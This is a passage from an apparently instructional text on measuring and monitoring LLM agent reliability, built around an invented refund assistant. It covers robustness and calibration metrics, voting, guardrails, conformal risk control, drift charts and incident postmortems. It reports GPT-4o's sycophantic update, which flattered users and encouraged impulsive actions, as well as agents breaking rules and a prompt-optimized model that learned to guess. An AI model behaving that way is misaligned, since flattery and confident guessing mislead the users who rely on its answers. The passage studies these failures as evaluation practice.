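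Strong agents can still be inconsistent. GPT-5.5 had a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Across the study, agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

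### Rewording and faults

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. On GAIA, the scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so rewording cut the most sensitive agent's accuracy by about a third. Tool faults reduced accuracy much less, and 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents can handle technical failures but still fail when a task is reworded.

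As in metamorphic testing, rewording a task may change it. In one of the paper's examples, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded task mentions France and is to find the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

The fault test may have been too easy. The software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but the paper's pseudocode retries each of these calls up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agent received errors on only about 2% of its calls.

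*ReliabilityBench* (2026) found the opposite in tests that included customer support and e-commerce. Its agents' performance fell more steeply under faults than under rewording. The refund team therefore can't assume that its assistant will handle order-system timeouts, and should test both faults and rewording on its own tools.

### Confidence and failure

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers group the results by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings score about 0.5. The Brier score, which reflects both properties, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result,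 with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

If the refund assistant rated its confidence at 90% after every conversation and was right 90% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated. But its ratings would be useless for deciding which conversations to hand to staff, because they would all be the same.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. However, captions in the paper's appendix describe severe overconfidence in all agents on τ-bench and confidence ratings that mostly carry no information about correctness. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's scores of 0.89 and 0.72.

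An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. This is why predictability scores rose for nearly every agent when the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks. A team should check its own answer keys before concluding that its assistant is overconfident.

### Why safety has a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of overall reliability because an average can hide a rare disaster. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, or about one in 16, with an average severity of 0.6, so its score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. A score that high can make the violations easy to overlook, so the refund team would learn more from the two figures separately, along with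 the traces of the worst violations.

### Limits and objections

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the code that connects a model to its tools) for each. Its safety scores depend on an LLM judge, and the choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. The researchers add that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in products that need a higher temperature. They also hadn't had a chance to test newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

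Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that measuring reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Under the consistency formula, an agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, whereas at 95% accuracy the lowest possible is 0.81. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to consistency as it approaches 100%, but it still doesn't show how an agent will respond to a new wording or how harmful its remaining failures will be.

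The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. The researchers reply that teams can reweight the metrics or leave out any that conflict with their aims. The refund team might ignore the order in which the assistant checks the policy and the delivery date, but require it to reach the same decision and pay the same amount every time.

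## What makes the behaviour less variable?

Once the refund team knows which conversations go wrong, it can choose a remedy. The right choice depends on the cause, as in these invented findings from error analysis:

| Finding | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some refusals explain how to appeal and others don't | The prompt never asks for it | State the requirement |
| The assistant guesses which of two orders the customer means | The customer didn't say | Have the assistant ask |
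| The assistant miscounts the days since delivery | The model is doing arithmetic | Do the calculation in code |
| The assistant promises forbidden refunds despite clear instructions | Persistent model error | Check replies, or hand doubtful cases to staff |

### Unstated requirements and missing information

It makes sense to try adding a sentence to the prompt first, because it takes little effort. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. On average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out. Models still met 41.1% of the unstated requirements at least 98% of the time, but that share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations,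 such as warning travellers about the weather.

Leaving requirements unstated also made behaviour less stable. Accuracy varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as it did for stated requirements, and large drops after a change of model version were almost twice as common. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

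Stating every requirement can also make a model less likely to meet them. As the prompts grew from 1 requirement to 19, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19%. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists. Yang and colleagues recommend stating only the requirements that the model doesn't meet by default. Software that searched for good ways to do this improved accuracy by 4.8% on average.

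No instruction can supply a fact that only the customer knows. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tested models on questions that lacked necessary details. On school maths problems of this kind, GPT-4.1 mini sensibly declined to answer 94.6% of the time and gave the reference answer 1.1% of the time. They then used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, to improve the model's score. Afterwards, the model declined only 15.8% of the time but gave the reference answer just 1.2% of the time, so it had mostly learned to guess.

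Giving the model a checklist of the details each task needs and letting it ask for them helped more. After ten turns of conversation, results improved by about 33 points on coding tasks and 14 points on maths. The study involved no real users, who might not know the answers, although a customer with two open orders can usually say which one contained the kettle.

### Code, output schemas and fixed model versions

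Moving a rule into code removes the model's variation from that step. The refund application could calculate the days since delivery and put "day 35, outside the refund window" in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to compare dates. The model might still ignore this line, so the refund tool should check the date again before it pays. This works for rules a programmer can write down exactly, but a rule such as "make exceptions for real hardship" still needs judgement.

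An output schema formally describes the structure an output must have. The refund assistant's schema might require an order number, an amount and one of three decisions. Software enforces the schema by assigning zero probability to any next token that would break the structure. The refund tool then never receives "about forty dollars" where it needs a number, but it can still receive the wrong number. Dobriban notes that such methods can secure basic formatting but not logical correctness. A badly designed schema can also cause errors. If it allows only "refund" and "refuse", the assistant has no way to hand over a $450 request.

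Many vendors also let an application name a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This prevents unexpected changes like the one in GPT-4o, but only until the vendor retires the old version. Using a dated version doesn't affect sampling or rounding.

### Voting over repeated answers

If errors persist after these repairs, the application can run the same request several times and act on the most common decision, a method researchers call self-consistency. The refund assistant would have to count decisions rather than whole replies, since the wording will differ each time, and finish counting before it calls the refund tool.

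Suppose each of three attempts is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. The gain disappears if the attempts share their errors, as these invented assistants show:

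| How often an attempt succeeds | One attempt | Majority of 3 | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time on every request | 80% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Always on 80% of requests, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always on 75% of requests, 20% of the time on the rest | 80% | 77.6% | 75% |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but makes the model fail more consistently on cases it usually gets wrong.

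Several experiments with voting have found that different runs or models make the same errors. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4%, against 78.5% for a single call, because the runs tended to misread a scene in the same way. Using different models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

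The correction for clustered test cases also applies to votes. If ρ is the correlation between errors, N attempts are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. A negative correlation would make voting unusually effective. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports negative correlations on competition maths problems, but they are a product of its method, which compares attempts at a problem with that problem's own success rate. This always gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the answers were. For eight attempts that is −0.14, the value reported, so it isn't evidence about shared errors. The paper's scores are more informative, and show no clear gain from varying the prompt. Dividing eight attempts among four solving strategies gave 38 to 40 right answers out of 50,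 against an average of 39.3 with one prompt throughout.

Models that reason at length seem to repeat the same wrong answer more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, eight times per problem. The chance that two wrong answers matched rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. Across eight models, going from one attempt to eight on those problems added about 1 point for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. Reasoning models had less room to improve, however, and both groups gained about a quarter of what was possible. After correction for multiple testing, giving confident answers more weight did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 tests.

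### Guardrails and retries

A guardrail is a check that runs before the user sees an output and can block, replace or redirect it. *AI Evals* advises keeping guardrails fast and simple, logging every time one fires, and treating false alarms as bugs, because customers notice them. It recommends almost never using an LLM judge as a guardrail, since judges are slow and can be inconsistent.

Suppose the refund assistant makes a forbidden promise in 2% of its 10,000 weekly conversations. A guardrail catches 90% of these promises and wrongly stops 3% of acceptable replies. (These figures are invented.)

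- Of the 200 bad replies, the guardrail stops 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,800 good replies, it stops 294.
- Staff receive 474 conversations, and 62% of them are false alarms.

Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take nearly 40 hours a week, about one full-time job. Because good replies are much more common than bad ones, halving the false alarm rate would spare staff 147 conversations, while raising the catch rate to 95% would stop only 10 more bad replies.

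The application could instead ask the model for a new reply, and involve staff only if the guardrail stops that one too. A conversation that led to one forbidden promise may well lead to another, so the new replies may be bad more often than the 2% expected if failures were independent. Suppose half of the new replies are bad in the 180 conversations where the guardrail stopped a forbidden promise. The guardrail stops 81 of these 90 bad replies and misses 9, so 29 forbidden promises reach customers instead of 20. Suppose also that something in the customer's message triggers the guardrail again in half of the 294 conversations where it stopped a good reply. Staff would then receive about 230 conversations instead of 474.

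The retry halves the staff's work, but it lets through nine more bad replies and makes 474 customers wait longer. Each further retry is another chance for a bad reply to get past the guardrail, so the team should limit the number of retries. Like a vote, a retry has to happen before the assistant calls the refund tool.

### Answering only when confident

The assistant can also abstain, answering only when a confidence score is above a threshold and sending everything else to staff. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of requests the assistant answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. With a good score, a higher threshold lowers both, so the team has to balance them.

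DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes ways to get a confidence score from a commercial model without access to its internals. The application can ask the model to rate its own answer, repeat the question and measure agreement, or use a second model trained to predict when the first is right. Agreement is an imperfect guide because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

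Changing a model's settings can reverse what a score predicts. In Althoubi's tests, when the smaller Qwen3 model assigned a high probability to its answer, this predicted success with reasoning switched off but failure with reasoning switched on. The team should therefore check its score on labelled cases from its own application, and again after any change to the model or its settings. *AI Evals* recommends including roughly equal numbers of questions that the assistant should and shouldn't answer, to reveal whether it refuses too often.

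Even with a score that perfectly separates wrong answers from right ones, a team must withhold some answers to bring its error rate down to a set limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share to withhold as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the share of all answers that are wrong and α is the largest share of wrong answers the team will accept among those it releases. With 9% of answers wrong and a limit of 5%, the team must withhold at least 4.2%, or about 420 conversations a week. This minimum assumes that every withheld answer is wrong, but a real score will also withhold some good ones.

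### Conformal risk control

Suppose the refund team wants at most 5% of customers to receive wrong answers. Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to set the threshold for that target. Its guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, although a poor score sends more work to staff.

1. The team collects 199 random recent conversations that played no part in developing the assistant or its score. An expert labels each answer right or wrong.
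2. For each possible threshold, the team counts the answers that are both wrong and confident enough for release. Raising the threshold can never increase this count.
3. The team adds 1 to the count, in case the next customer's answer is wrong too, and divides by 200.
4. The team chooses the lowest threshold for which the result is at most 5%. Since (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%, the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong answers.

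If the team considered only the four options below (the results are invented), it would choose 70%. The assistant would then send 28 of the 199 conversations to staff, equivalent to about 1,400 a week.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong answers released | (Wrong + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 18 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 184 | 13 | 7.0% |
| 70% | 171 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 140 | 5 | 3.0% |

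The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the 199 labelled cases and the next customer's case were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the team could add the next case to the other 199, it could find the lowest threshold that releases at most 10 wrong answers among all 200. Any of the 200 cases was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is among the wrong answers released is at most 10/200, or 5%. The team's real threshold releases at most 9 wrong answers among the 199 labelled cases, and so at most 10 among all 200. It is therefore at least as high as the hypothetical threshold, and the chance that it releases a wrong answer in the next case is also at most 5%.

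The guarantee is that the next customer has at most a 5% chance of receiving a wrong answer, averaged over both customers and the possible sets of 199 cases. The 5% is a share of all customers, including those the assistant sends to staff, so if it answered only 40% of customers, up to 12.5% of its answers could be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard theorem doesn't directly cover the error rate among the answers given, because raising the threshold can remove right answers and so increase that rate. An assistant that never answers also meets the guarantee, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out.

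The 5% limit also holds only on average across possible sets of 199 cases, and the team has just one set. If it can set the threshold to any value, the true rate may exceed 5% for nearly half of such sets, and 7.7% for about one in 20. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter method, Learn then Test, which limits the risk with high probability instead of on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the team could let through only 4 wrong answers among the 199.

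The guarantee fails when live cases differ from the labelled ones, because the next customer is then no longer interchangeable with the earlier ones. Suppose the assistant releases wrong answers in 20% of gift card conversations and 4% of the others. When gift cards account for 5% of conversations, the overall rate is 4.8%. If they rise to 25% after Christmas, the rate becomes 8%, even though the assistant and the threshold haven't changed. The guarantee can also break if the team changes the prompt or model, or adds extra failures to the labelled set. It covers only what the expert counts as wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about database queries, where the reported risk depends on the choice of labels.

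### Automatic prompt optimization

Teams can also have software search for a better prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a well-known system that needs a starting prompt, a scoring method and examples divided into a feedback set and a validation set. It repeats these steps:

1. Select a prompt from a pool that at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few feedback examples and collect the traces, scores and any explanations of what went wrong.
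3. Show these to an LLM, which diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same examples, and discard it if it scores no better.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. During the search, it builds on prompts that score highest on at least one validation example, favouring those that do so on many. A prompt that handles gift cards unusually well can therefore contribute to later versions despite a mediocre average. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the current best prompt.

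Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, raised Qwen3 8B's score by only 3.7 points and used 24,000 runs per task, about six times as many as GEPA.

Tests on newer models have found less consistent gains. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports that GEPA raised accuracy on maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several passages. GPT-4.1 Mini had gained most on HotpotQA in the original study, but there the system also had to search for the passages. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that hand-written prompts beat GEPA's final prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks tested.

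The search can also overfit the examples it uses to choose a prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, examined 17 runs of their own optimizer that ended with a changed prompt. The average gain was 7.9 points on validation examples but 5.2 on test examples. Of the 12 runs that improved on the validation examples, 3 got worse on the test examples. In a separate experiment, letting the optimizer learn from the test examples inflated the test score from 73.4% to 95.3%.

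Fresh test cases from the same source may not reveal every problem. *TextReg* (2026) describes how optimized prompts accumulate narrow instructions that work on the examples but fail on related tasks. For instance, if every refund example that mentions illness is a late request, an optimizer might add "refuse customers who say they were ill". The prompt would pass similar saved cases but refuse a sick customer who asked on time, on day 10.

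### Should a team optimize its prompt early?

*AI Evals* advises against automatic prompt optimization until the team has good evals, and then accepts it for the last stretch of improvement. Writing a prompt forces people to work out what they want, and they may never do so if they hand the job to software too soon. An optimizer improves only the score it receives, so it can't discover failure modes that nobody has measured. Criteria drift can also mean that the score no longer matches what the team wants.

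The reason for optimizing a prompt early is that a rough prompt has the most room for improvement. In a pilot for *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, neither optimizer improved on a hand-tuned prompt. GEPA also writes its revisions in plain language, so an engineer reading them may notice a requirement that the original prompt left out.

Waiting seems wiser for the refund assistant as a whole, because the team is still deciding what makes a refusal acceptable. Starting early is less risky for a narrow job such as extracting order numbers from messages, because code can check every answer and the definition of a correct answer is unlikely to change.

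## How is a live application checked for change?

After every change to the assistant, the refund team reruns its regression set, which is made up of saved examples used to check whether known failures have returned. Suppose all 120 examples pass on both Monday and Friday. The team then has good evidence that the week's changes didn't bring those failures back, but it doesn't know how often the assistant failed its customers.

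The team chose the examples to cover past failures and important tasks, so they aren't a random sample of the week's requests. They stay the same when customers start asking about something new, and they may run on a test system instead of the one that serves customers. Ordinary monitoring of error rates and response times can miss bad outputs, such as a refund that breaks the policy but goes through quickly and without an error message. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live outputs beyond these two measures.

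### Four sources of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or the grader that alters results. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that it has more possible sources in LLM applications than in traditional machine learning, including the retrieval system, the tools and the rules on refusals. The refund team can group them like this:

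| What changes | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Gift card questions multiply after Christmas | Compare failure rates within each kind of request |
| The application | Somebody edits the refund policy | Run the old and new versions on the same cases |
| The provider's model or servers | The vendor moves traffic to new hardware | Send the same fixed prompts every day |
| The judge | The vendor updates the judge's model | Regrade traces that an expert has labelled |

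Any of these can produce the same rise on a chart. In the earlier gift card example, the rate of wrong answers rose from 4.8% to 8% only because more customers asked about gift cards. The reported failure rate can also rise when only the judge changes. If 95% of replies are good and the judge starts accepting 86% of the good ones instead of 90%, the reported rate rises by 3.8 points. The team should save the versions of the prompt, policy, model and judge with each trace, so it can see what else changed when the rate rose.

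### What to sample

*AI Evals* suggests running cheap checks on every live trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample. For the refund team, that might mean:

| Check | Traffic | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks | Every conversation | Count clear violations, such as a refund paid on day 35 |
| LLM judge | 200 random conversations a day | Estimate the failure rate |
| Expert reading, targeted | 10–20 conversations a week with complaints, retries or unusual length | Find new kinds of failure |
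| Expert reading, random | Some of the conversations the judge has graded | Check the judge and find failures it doesn't look for |

The targeted conversations don't count towards the failure rate.

### A control chart for the failure rate

Shewhart's control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The usual limits are three standard errors (three sigma) either side of the baseline. Suppose the refund assistant's baseline failure rate is 5%, and the grading is perfect for now. With 200 random conversations a day, the upper limit is

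5% + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 5% + 3 × 1.54% = 9.6%

The upper limit is 19.2 failures in 200 conversations, so the team investigates on any day with 20 or more. The lower limit is about 0.4%. A day with no failures would fall below it, more likely because the grader was broken than because the assistant made no mistakes.

If the true rate rises to 8%, 300 more conversations fail each week. But the average day's sample contains 16 failures, which is still within the limits. The binomial formula gives a 17.9% chance of at least 20 failures on any one day, so the first alarm comes after about 5.6 days on average (1/0.179). By then, about 240 more conversations have failed. The chance that there has still been no alarm is 25% after one week and 6% after two.

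### The cumulative-sum chart

The daily chart is slow because it judges each day separately, so five slightly bad days in a row count for nothing. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds them up. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the usual formula:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here Xᵢ is the number of failures on day i, μ₀ is the normal number and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The team usually sets K at half the rise it wants to detect. To detect a rise from 10 failures a day to 16, the team sets K at 3. Each day, it adds that day's failures to the running total and subtracts 13. If the total would fall below zero, the team sets it to zero.

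Suppose the team investigates when the running total reaches 9, and the next four days have 14, 17, 12 and 18 failures. The daily chart gives no alarm, because no day reaches 20. The running total is 1, 5, 4 and then 9, which triggers an alarm on the fourth day.

The two charts compare as follows, with the total starting from zero when the rate rises:

| True failure rate | Daily limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
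| 5% (no change) | One false alarm every 375 days | One every 500 days |
| 7% | 14.5 days to an alarm | 7.3 days |
| 8% | 5.6 days | 3.6 days |

CUSUM therefore detects both rises sooner and gives fewer false alarms. It helps little with a large jump, since a rise to 15% would almost certainly trigger either chart on the first day. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, also finds CUSUM effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes.

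### False alarms and weekly cycles

One false alarm a year is tolerable, but a team that keeps separate daily charts for ten failure modes, each with that rate, would get one about every five weeks. Wider limits would reduce false alarms but also delay alarms about real changes.

*AI Evals* suggests investigating when the lower end of a metric's confidence interval crosses a threshold. If the refund team used a 95% Wilson interval and a threshold of 5%, 17 failures in a day would trigger an investigation. The team would detect a rise in the failure rate to 8% in 2.3 days on average, but would have a false alarm about every six weeks. That trade-off may be worthwhile if an investigation means reading 20 traces, but not if it means waking an engineer at night.

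Regular cycles also cause false alarms. Suppose the failure rate is normally 4% on weekdays and 7.5% at weekends, when customers can't reach the shop's staff. The average is still 5%, but the daily chart would give about 12 false alarms a year, nearly all at weekends. Its limit would also be too high to detect a real weekday rise quickly. The team could use a separate baseline for each day of the week, or combine each week's 1,400 conversations into one point. The weekly limit would be about 6.7%, and a rise to 8% that lasted the whole week would have about a 96% chance of crossing it. However, the team wouldn't find out until the end of the week.

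Clusters also make daily rates vary more than the formula for the limits allows, for example when a badly worded promotion leads dozens of customers to ask the same question. The team can check for this by comparing the spread of past daily rates with the 1.54 points the formula predicts. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* notes that research on drift in machine learning rarely discusses this ordinary variation, although quality engineers usually set both K and the alarm threshold in proportion to it.

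### When a judge counts the failures

Reading 200 conversations a day at 36 seconds each would take two hours, so most teams would use an LLM judge. The judge's errors make a change much harder to detect. In the invented refund example, the team's judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. It would reject 13.5% of conversations at the baseline and 15.6% after the share of bad answers rises to 8%, and the upper limit for its daily results would be about 20.8%. An alarm would take more than five weeks on average to go off, instead of 5.6 days.

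If the judge graded all of the roughly 1,430 conversations a day, the average delay would fall to about four days. Grading more conversations can't correct the judge's bias, but the bias matters less when the team is looking for a change, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

Another option is to combine the judge's grades with a few human labels, as in prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on question-answering benchmarks where the mix of questions changed over time. Adding a model's labels to a limited number of human ones significantly shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter risk estimates.

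Researchers are also adapting control charts to LLM systems. Xie treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection, but the article is an argument and reports no experiments. Xie adds that after a real change, the team may have to suspend guarantees such as those of conformal risk control and rebuild them on new data. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies agents that learn or drift after release. According to Xie's summary, a fixed baseline may be inadequate for such agents. A baseline that moves with recent data would avoid some false alarms, but it could also hide a slow decline.

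### Detecting a change in the provider's model

A team that buys access to a model can check for changes by repeatedly sending it the same prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The researchers recorded the probabilities of a single output token and compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24. In just over four months they detected 37 changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because their weights are published. The providers hadn't published a list of real changes to check these results against, so the researchers counted only shifts that were large both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's past behavior.

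Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes from the output text alone. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, so that even a slight change to the model alters how often each one appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of this kind and worked on 131 endpoints. But a change in the model can also break the ties, and the team may then need to find new prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids the need for new prompts by using one fixed set for every endpoint, with an always-valid test.

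These methods can show that the model has changed, but not whether it now handles refunds worse. After an alarm, the team still has to run its own evals.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Monitoring can't detect a failure that nobody measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

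OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Offline evals generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evals measured sycophancy. The company chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

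OpenAI then watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because users tend to approve of flattery and the test would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI believes its training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

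Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evals to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

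- From 5 August, the routing software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company balanced its traffic on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious mistakes in code.
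- A code change released at about the same time exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's operations for the hardware. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

Users noticed that Claude's responses had become worse before Anthropic's evals detected it. About 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages often went there too. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evals "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. User reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware.

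The first bug would have been hard to detect from the overall failure rate alone. Suppose 0.8% of the refund assistant's conversations went to faulty servers and every one of them failed. The overall failure rate would rise from 5% to about 5.8%, and the daily chart would take 83 days on average to give an alarm. If 16% of conversations went to faulty servers, the overall rate would rise to about 20%, and the chart would almost certainly give an alarm the same day. The team could detect the fault much sooner by plotting the failure rate for each group of servers, but customers of a commercial model usually can't see which server answered.

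Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes and replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler fault with an exact one. It also developed more sensitive evals, promised to run evals continuously on the systems that serve customers, and added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests and thought the company was relying too much on evals. Hearn has a point about the compiler fault, since an ordinary test can check whether a function keeps the largest of a set of numbers. But the fault came and went depending on unrelated operations, so a simple test could have missed it.

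A larger set of evals can still miss a drop in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how three product changes in March and April 2026 made the coding agent worse. At first, neither staff use nor evals reproduced the problems. One change added an instruction to the agent's prompt to keep replies short, and it had passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one eval showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals for every change to this prompt and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

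### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems people face when monitoring live applications. NIST published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, which by NIST's count had more than 250 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, much as a team groups its notes in error analysis.

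The report divides monitoring into six categories. For the refund assistant, they might cover these questions:

| Category | Question for the refund team |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still apply the policy correctly? |
| Operations | Do the order system and refund tool respond in time? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the refusals? |
| Security | Can a customer trick the assistant into paying? |
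| Compliance | Does the assistant follow consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it treat some groups of customers worse? |

On functionality, participants seemed more concerned about how to measure than what to measure. They had trouble setting baselines and alarm thresholds, detecting drift, and finding correct answers to compare live outputs with. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected them. Participants also wanted trusted standards. They disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

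The report collects opinions and doesn't test any monitoring method, so a team can't use it to choose a chart. It does suggest that the refund team's difficulties are common.

### Rereading traces and rechecking the judge

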